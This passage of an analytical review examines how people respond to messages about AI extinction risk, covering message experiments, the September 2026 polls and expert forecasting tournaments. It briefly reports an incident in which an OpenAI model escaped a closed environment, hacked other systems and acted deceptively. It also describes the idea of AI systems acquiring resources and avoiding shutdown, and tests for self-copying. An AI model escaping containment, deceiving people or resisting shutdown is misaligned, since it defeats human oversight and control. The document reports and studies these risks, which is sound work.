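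The average correlation between pairs of the 16 concerns was also 0.48, so people who worried more about jobs tended to worry more about superintelligence too. A ranking hides this because it makes it look as if people worry about one instead of the other.

The study included a small experiment on persuasion. About half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence mentioned a possible end to all life on Earth. People who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant.

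Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference, but the study was too small to support that. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, the increase was about 0.16 standard deviations, and a comparison of two groups of 200 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more. Since both groups had read about all 16 problems, the experiment also can't show whether reading about them raises concern.

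### Do concrete harms make people act?

The closest to a direct test is a British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the randomised, preregistered trial involved 3,467 adults in March 2026. The researchers measured willingness to act after participants had read about AI harms. Environmental damage scored 100 on their index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

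| | Seismic Foundation | Clearer Thinking | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people were asked about | Which message was most compelling | How concerned they were | How willing they were to act |
| Jobs | 1st of 6 themes | 4th of 16 concerns | 58 out of 100 |
| Relationships or children | Children 2nd | Relationships 15th | Relationships 38 |
| Catastrophe | Existential risk last | Superintelligence 13th | Extinction 14 |

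Catastrophe ranked near the bottom in all three studies, but the top-ranked harm varied. This is a reason to test each harm separately rather than assume that any concrete message will work.

An index like this can make a small difference look large. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that Social Change Lab set the most effective message to 100 and scaled the others to it. If the scores are proportional to the messages' effects and the environmental message raised petition signing by ten percentage points, the extinction message would have raised it by 1.4 points. If the environmental message raised signing by one point, the ranking would be the same, but a campaigner could reasonably ignore the differences. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but that figure combines people who read about different harms.

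Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had requested $52,750 for research of this kind, with eight groups per experiment. If the British trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly eight percentage points in petition signing. The proposal lists the organisation's recent funders, including the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund, but doesn't specify which of them, if any, would pay for the AI research.

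A larger experiment gives campaigners a reason to be careful with messages about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It showed some of them competing political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation, and measured whether participants signed petitions on Change.org.

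The arguments moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions but reduced their engagement with political action and their support for the most extreme petitions. Battiston and colleagues see this as one reason politicians have hesitated to make AI a bigger issue.

These results don't necessarily contradict the British trial. A political argument about who should gain or lose from automation differs from a plain description of lost jobs, and may put people off by sounding partisan. But together, the results show that a message can succeed on one outcome and fail on another. An organisation that tested only policy preferences would have chosen the arguments in the three-country experiment and then collected fewer signatures.

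People also seem to respond more to concrete harms outside experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after the Center for AI Safety's statement, whereas searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when the news covered Raine's death. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google's chart shows searches relative to its highest point, so a large peak for one phrase can make changes in the others hard to see. The searches also reflect how much coverage each story received.

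*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* similarly compares the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania. About 300 people attended the protest, while the petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest, and the petitioners wanted to stop a building near their homes. Their success does not show that people will campaign for safer AI.

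### What campaign groups and pollsters found in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans used dials to record their moment-to-moment reactions to a script. The results, reported in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), suggest that extinction warnings and concrete examples may work best together.

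The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of leading AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped a closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the incident made future dangers seem plausible to people who had dismissed them as fearmongering.

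This is some of the most relevant evidence on quoting prominent people, since it suggests that their authority sways some audiences more than others. But it is weak evidence that the incident caused the change, because Engagious compared different people in different weeks, had no control group, and also changed other parts of the script. The August version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Engagious' summary doesn't name a client or funder.

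The script that Engagious recommends starts with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then moves to the Hugging Face incident, possible catastrophes and finally specific rules. An experiment could test whether this order matters by giving some people the same material with the possible catastrophes first.

Other tests suggest that people respond to messages that blame someone. In Britain, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* found that the strongest of five policy messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making and what should be done about it. It also found that only one of the approaches tested appealed to supporters of both the Green Party and the right-wing party Reform UK: presenting regulation as a way to rein in billionaires' power over technology. Most Reform voters preferred this to a pro-business alternative, though this preference doesn't show that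 either would change their minds.

American voters liked a similar message. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, asked voters about statements by prominent people with strong opinions on AI. One of the two most popular was that AI was working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helping to install a rich elite. By contrast, only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI might be the best thing civilisation has created, and 31% disagreed.

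The institute measured agreement, so its results are weak evidence about persuasion. Many voters already held such views. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for managing the displacement of entire industries.

Blame may also help explain the British trial, in which anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People can easily get angry with a company that builds a data centre or lays off workers. Extinction warnings often describe a danger without naming anyone who is causing it, though a campaigner could say that particular companies are knowingly taking the risk. None of these tests compared that message with an ordinary extinction warning.

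### Would action on concrete harms reduce the risk of extinction?

Advocates who worry about extinction might talk about jobs and children because they expect the resulting laws to help with extinction risk as well as these harms. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicides linked to chatbots. Public anger about these deaths could lead to mandatory safety testing, independent audits, company liability and whistleblower protection, which governments could later apply to more dangerous systems.

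*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges that a narrow campaign about concrete harms might not lead to a broad law. Legislators could satisfy the public with age limits or warning labels and then move on, and companies could portray the campaign as a moral panic. The article offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent, because the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell helped bring about a law that now covers much more than the content that harmed her. A few successful examples can't show how often narrow campaigns lead to broad laws, and the article calls this link the least proven part of its argument.

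Engagious found that people supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. These included safety tests, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Campaigners for such policies may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is likely.

Some proposals are harder to justify without citing the risk of catastrophe. A parent who wants safer chatbots has little reason to support an international ban on superintelligence, and a worker who fears automation might prefer retraining or higher taxes on AI companies. An extinction warning could therefore be the better message for a ban or a long pause, even if most people find it less compelling. This would fit Roniger's result on the six-month pause.

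## What happened to public opinion when researchers' estimates made headlines in September 2026?

After the September warnings, most Americans told pollsters they worried about AI threatening humanity. The polls don't show that a researcher's estimate caused this worry, and they give little sign of a sudden jump. Two pollsters each asked a question before the warnings and repeated it afterward. The answers changed by three points in one poll and hardly at all in the other, though neither question was about extinction.

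### The warnings and the reaction

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned in the second week of September. In a post on X, he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. The story became much bigger when Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

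Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had already given similar or higher estimates of extinction risk without causing as much uproar. An estimate may attract much more attention when it comes from an employee backing a colleague's resignation. Or the public may have been readier to listen after a year of rapid AI progress.

Amodei responded with a long essay that asked the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. President Trump dismissed the warnings. He wrote in a September post, quoted in EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

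Some politicians sided with the researchers. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

Some commentators treated Hubinger's post as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from going public. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

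Yet *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can consistently doubt a company's assurance that its product is safe and still believe its warning that the product is dangerous.

### Majorities were worried, but the questions differed

At least four pollsters published results on AI in the second half of September. In addition to the Politico and Quinnipiac polls, there was a CBS News poll on whether AI might harm people, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported one on AI's impact on society.

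| Pollster | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% (63% in total) |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
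| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society | Negative 39%, positive 11% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35% (73% in total) |

YouGov has asked a similar question since 2023, and in June 2025 it found that 43% were concerned. The gap between this figure and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that fear of extinction rose by 30 points, because the questions differ. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", which is a much stronger statement than Quinnipiac's. A person can be concerned that a future system could potentially threaten survival without being concerned that AI will end the human race.

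The answer options also affect the results. Politico's 63% includes everyone who called the risk moderate. Without them, the figure is 37%. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 13% of people said they weren't sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding YouGov's unsure respondents raises the share who were concerned from 46% to 53%.

The wording of policy questions also made a large difference. Politico's respondents mostly chose between pausing AI development, which 48% preferred, and continuing it, which 31% preferred. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many of the people who backed a pause in Politico's poll might have chosen a slowdown if Politico had offered that option.

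Polls from before the warnings are just as hard to compare with these. When YouGov asked earlier about possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The gap between that figure and Politico's 63% might include a real increase in fear, but it can't be separated from the effect of the different questions.

### Did answers to the same question change?

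Reuters and Ipsos offer the best comparison, because they asked about AI's impact on society in August and again just after the warnings. The share who called the impact negative rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since they began asking the question, though they only began in March.

Chance could explain this rise. The September poll has a margin of error of three points, and if the August poll was about as large, the margin for the difference between them is about four points (3 × √2). A real rise of three points is also plausible, because short messages change people's views only a little in experiments.

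Even if the rise was real, it might have happened without the warnings. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society grew from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, with no event like Coxon's resignation to explain it. That is about two points a month, which is not much slower than three points in a month.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from its March poll. The warnings didn't cause a general turn against AI large enough to show up in the polls.

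The September warnings could still have raised fear of extinction, because a person who uses AI happily at work can also come to believe that it might kill everyone. People already distinguish between kinds of danger. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The warnings were largely about losing control of AI systems, so a question about everyday life could easily fail to measure their effect.

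### What YouGov's repeated question shows

The longest record of concern about extinction starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The table shows the share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned each time pollsters used this wording. The 2024 figure is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which describes a survey that matches YouGov's in wording and timing.

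| Date and sample | Concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023, 20,810 adults | 46% |
| November 2023, 1,989 adults | 43% |
| November–December 2024, 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025, 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

Concern fell by about ten points and then recovered most of the loss, so it has not risen steadily over the long run. The six-point increase between March and June 2025 only just exceeds the margin of error for the change. YouGov gives a margin of about four points for the June poll, and if the March poll's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is nearly six points.

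The Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction between YouGov's two 2023 polls. Like the September warnings, the statement put the fear of extinction in the headlines, but concern was three points lower in November than in April. The statement may have raised concern for a few weeks, but any such effect had gone by then. This comparison is weak evidence, partly because the April poll came soon after the public letter calling for a pause, when concern may already have been unusually high.

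### Liberals became more worried and conservatives didn't

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are now concerned, a gap of 17 points.

Sampling error can't plausibly explain the 19-point rise in concern among liberals. A typical YouGov poll of 1,100 people might include about 300 liberals, and the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about eight points. The one-point fall among conservatives is well within the margin.

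It is less clear whether the September warnings influenced the 61% figure. YouGov numbers its articles in sequence, and this one falls after a report on a poll of 28–31 August and before *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the warnings. So YouGov probably interviewed people before 8 September or within a few days of it. The order isn't proof, since YouGov could have started an article and added newer results later. But without confirmed interview dates, we can't treat the 61% as a response to Hubinger's estimate.

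There are also signs of a partisan gap before September. In an earlier YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question didn't name AI, so the results can't be added to the trend, but they make it less likely that the gap appeared suddenly.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump voters. About the same share of each group thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a larger gap in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Those risks could include lost jobs and misinformation as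 well as extinction, so Democrats and Republicans may disagree more about AI in general than about whether it could kill everyone.

Cues from politicians could plausibly have caused the split. Trump has promoted AI and dismissed the existential risk, and people often adopt the positions of politicians they support or reject those of politicians they dislike. This would explain why conservatives didn't become more worried even as AI became more powerful. It could also explain some of the rise in worry among liberals, if they came to associate AI with Trump.

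Another possibility is that different people now call themselves liberal. YouGov did not necessarily interview the same people in 2023 and 2026. If some moderates who feared AI started to describe themselves as liberal, concern among liberals would rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. This shift probably doesn't explain all 19 points, but only a study that follows the same people over time could rule it out.

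Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023, which is a reason to doubt that they naturally resist extinction warnings. If cues from politicians opened the gap, prominent Republicans could narrow it by beginning to take the risk seriously.

### Did any rise last?

Americans remained wary of AI in October and November, but there isn't enough evidence to show whether the September warnings had a lasting effect.

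Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters from 30 September to 5 October. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. The similarity to Politico's 63% from three weeks earlier doesn't mean that concern held steady, because the polls asked different questions and Politico's covered all adults.

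The one real trend in the same poll is that the share of voters who opposed letting the US government use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose to 57%, from 49% in August 2025. Americans became more wary of AI over those 14 months, but the September warnings were only one of many possible causes.

Voters were still more likely to see AI as a danger to jobs than to humanity. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports from the same poll that 84% considered AI a threat to American workers. On 8 October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held the view in its title. In November, Reuters and Ipsos found that 56% of registered voters disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and 26% approved. A voter could disapprove out of concern about extinction, jobs or data centres, or out of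 a general dislike of the president.

Between October and early December, no pollster appears to have repeated the Politico, Quinnipiac or YouGov question about the end of humanity. A repeat poll would need roughly four times as many people as YouGov usually interviews to reliably detect a lasting rise of three points.

### Why the polls can't isolate the number

Even a perfect measurement of opinion before and after the warnings couldn't isolate the effect of Hubinger's estimate, because so much else changed at the same time.

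Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so people heard the estimate from someone whose job is to make AI safe and whose employer profits from selling it. Coxon had just given up a job over the same danger, which may have been more convincing than any probability. Hubinger's post might have had the same effect if it had given a lower number or said only that the risk was "unacceptably high". Many Americans already put the risk at around 10%, so anchoring on Hubinger's figure wouldn't necessarily have raised their estimates.

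The volume of coverage could also have raised concern by making the danger seem important. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. They had therefore heard about Amodei's position or something like it, but may never have seen an extinction estimate. Politico began its interviews the day after the *New York Times* covered Amodei's essay on 12 September, so everyone in its poll answered after both the researchers' warnings and the call for a slowdown.

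Other news about AI was frightening too. The Hugging Face incident horrified people in Engagious' August focus groups, weeks before Hubinger's post. Quinnipiac's pollsters introduced their results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", not any estimate of extinction risk. Americans were also angry about data centres, power bills and jobs before September.

Comparing people who heard the warnings with people who didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because people who pay attention to AI tend to be more worried to begin with. In the 2024 survey, 36% of all respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In the earlier YouGov poll on causes of extinction, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If a poll showed more fear among people who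 had read Hubinger's post, the reason might be that those readers already followed AI news.

### What a stronger design would need

A pollster could learn much more by interviewing a similar number of people every day and randomly choosing each person's interview day. Chance would then determine who answers before an unexpected warning and who answers after it, almost as in an experiment. The random choice matters because people who reply straight away may differ from those who reply only after several reminders. If early respondents care more about technology, concern will seem to fall during the survey even when nobody's views change.

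With 200 interviews a day, a poll would need about eight days on each side of the event to reliably detect a jump of five percentage points. Other news could also shift opinion in that time. A shorter period would reduce that problem but could detect only larger jumps.

Separating the effects of Hubinger's estimate and Coxon's resignation would be harder still. If two full days had passed between the posts, the pollster would have 400 interviews from that period to compare with, say, 1,600 from before the resignation, and could reliably detect only a jump of about eight points or more. Measuring the estimate's effect would then require a similar comparison, with the resignation still fresh in people's minds.

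Following the same people over time would also help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a panel about AI in February and March and again in June and July. If a panel like this answered the same questions after September, researchers could see who had changed their minds, and check whether liberals had become more worried or people who were already worried had become liberals. In its second round, the center interviewed 652 people between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July. Splitting the interviews this way is useful because an event that falls between the two periods affects only the later group's answers.

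Researchers should also ask about a danger that the warnings didn't mention, such as nuclear war. If worry about nuclear war rose as much as worry about AI, the cause was probably a general increase in anxiety. Asking about AI and electricity bills would show whether people had turned against AI as a whole or had become more afraid of extinction in particular.

These designs could show the combined effect of the September events on public opinion, but not the effect of the probability alone. Measuring that would still take a randomised experiment that shows the probability to some participants and not others, and the news story reached so many people that it is now harder to find participants who don't already know Hubinger's figure.

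## Do experts and well-informed audiences change their minds?

Experts and skilled forecasters barely change their estimates of extinction risk when they debate people who disagree with them, even over several months. People who know less about the subject may be easier to persuade. At one Harvard event, newcomers raised their estimates much more than self-described experts did. The small changes among well-informed people could mean that they have already taken the evidence into account or that they are too entrenched to respond to it.

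### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI ran the largest test from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI or on other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Karger described its four stages in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published:

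1. Participants made their own forecasts before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts debated each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts.

At every stage, participants explained their reasoning and could revise their numbers. FRI paid prizes to people whose comments their teammates voted most useful, and it set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. It had no practical way to reward people for being right about 2100, so they earned nothing for their own extinction estimates. Instead, it rewarded them for accurately predicting what superforecasters and experts would say about the long-run risks.

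Over the tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the median superforecaster's fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. After months of contact with more worried people, the typical superforecaster had become less worried.

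The drop in the experts' estimates isn't clear evidence of persuasion either. Karger noted that AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which may have reassured them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts left the study, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median estimate would fall without anyone changing their mind. Karger thought the people who left would not have changed their estimates much.

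Karger recalled that in some of the debates, experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from AI over a century at 10%. A superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the argument would make no progress. On other questions, people changed their forecasts when someone pointed out a key fact they had forgotten. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that informed people want the reasons behind a number.

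The format may also have made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One participant usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

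FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people, more conversation and AI risk as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts from the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

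The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. A moderator usually joined the calls, and each participant had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from organisations including Google DeepMind, and read essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity.

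The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so these estimates aren't directly comparable with the tournament's.

The sceptics' tiny rise is not evidence of persuasion. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error, and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

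Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none of the group raised theirs, but the sceptics' arguments may not have been the main reason. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about how governments and society would respond to AI. One of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention to the risk had grown, "culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures". That statement was probably the Center for AI Safety's, which came out as the project was ending.

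If an extinction warning succeeds and experts see governments taking the danger seriously, they have good reason to lower their estimates of the risk. In that case, anyone who measured the warning's success by whether experts' estimates rose would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

The project is a hard test of persuasion because Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had given estimates below 1% in the tournament, so people persuaded by the tournament's arguments would not have qualified as sceptics. With 11 people on each side, the results are also weak evidence of how experts in general would respond.

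### What the two sides disagreed about

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the other side's own. The sceptics knew, for example, that the concerned group worried about "instrumental convergence", the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Listing an argument doesn't prove full understanding, but these participants had spent far more time on the subject than any campaign's audience could be expected to.

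Both sides expected AI to become very powerful. They differed much more about when it would become dangerous.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
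| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The "very bad outcomes" included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. This category is broader than existential catastrophe, which helps explain the closer agreement, as does the longer period.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences in outlook that went beyond AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of real systems behaving dangerously.

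The project looked for events before 2030 that might settle the dispute. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants estimated how likely this was and what they would believe if it happened. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

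A sceptic can expect little change without being stubborn, because someone with a low estimate cannot consistently think a large increase is likely. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance of soon seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. The average of their possible future estimates would then be at least 0.2% (20% of 1%). That is twice their current estimate, so they should already have raised it. To be consistent, they can think there is at most a 10% chance of reaching 1%.

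Sceptics can still react strongly to surprising evidence. According to Karger, the sceptics gave the METR finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold increase, though only 0.9 percentage points.

### Who has been right about AI so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the tournament's short-run questions that now have answers. It found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI performance, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

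This doesn't necessarily make the AI experts' higher extinction estimates more credible, because someone who underestimates how soon AI will win a mathematics medal could still be right that it won't kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

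The scores give superforecasters a good reason to expect faster AI progress. If their extinction estimates were low partly because they expected slow progress, they should have raised those estimates at least a little. Asking them again would show whether they have.

### The Harvard event

The Harvard audience heard about an hour of mostly one side of the argument. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments and common questions to him, and the audience asked its own questions.

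Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. People who had heard less about the subject changed their estimates more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
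| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of the chosen range as each person's estimate. A move from 59% to 61% would therefore count as a 20-point rise, while a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change. The mean is less sensitive to a few people crossing one boundary, and it rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

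The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who attended, 40 answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second survey, the answers from those who completed both would overstate how persuasive the talk was.

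Soares tried to persuade the audience and then helped analyse whether he had succeeded. Kestin had moderated the discussion. They published their questions and acknowledged many of the study's limits, but independent researchers would have had less of a stake in the result. The study also lacked a control group. If more people apply for such an event than the hall can hold, organisers could create one by admitting a random half, then survey everyone by email a week later. The delayed email survey would reduce the social pressure to agree with the speaker and show whether the effect lasted.

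The difference between newcomers and experts is harder to dismiss than the overall rise. Every group had similar estimates before the talk, so newcomers didn't have more room to move up. Random changes would have gone in both directions, yet none of the 15 people who had heard only a little moved down. But newcomers may have felt more pressure to agree with a confident speaker.

Another problem is that participants rated their prior familiarity only after the event. People who found the talk eye-opening may have decided they hadn't known much before, and those who were unimpressed may have been more willing to call themselves experts.

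The result for experts is especially uncertain. Only two of the ten changed their answer, both downward, which would happen a quarter of the time if experts who move are equally likely to go up or down. Experts also may not differ from the next most familiar group, people who had heard "a great deal". If each expert had that group's 22% chance of moving up, none of the ten would do so about 8% of the time.

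### Would teaching experts about AI safety make them more worried?

AI experts can know little about the arguments for extinction risk. When Field surveyed 111 of them, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Only 21% knew the idea at least fairly well. The paper's summary mistakenly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it at all.

Experts who knew AI safety concepts better tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

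The correlations are weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23²). Its correlation with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. Most experts (77%) held that view anyway.

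Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The makeup of the sample could produce a correlation too, because about 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

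A rough calculation shows how much this small group could matter. On a five-point scale, safety researchers' agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.75 points lower than other experts'. Suppose that they also scored 2 points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and that familiarity made no difference to anyone's beliefs *within* either group. With standard deviations of 1.19 for the belief and an assumed 1.3 for familiarity, the correlation across the whole sample would be

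−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.75 × 2) / (1.19 × 1.3) ≈ −0.19

That is most of the −0.23 in the survey. Under these assumptions, teaching the concept to a sceptical engineer would not change their mind, even though the survey would show a correlation. A simple first step would be to check whether the correlation remains after excluding the safety researchers.

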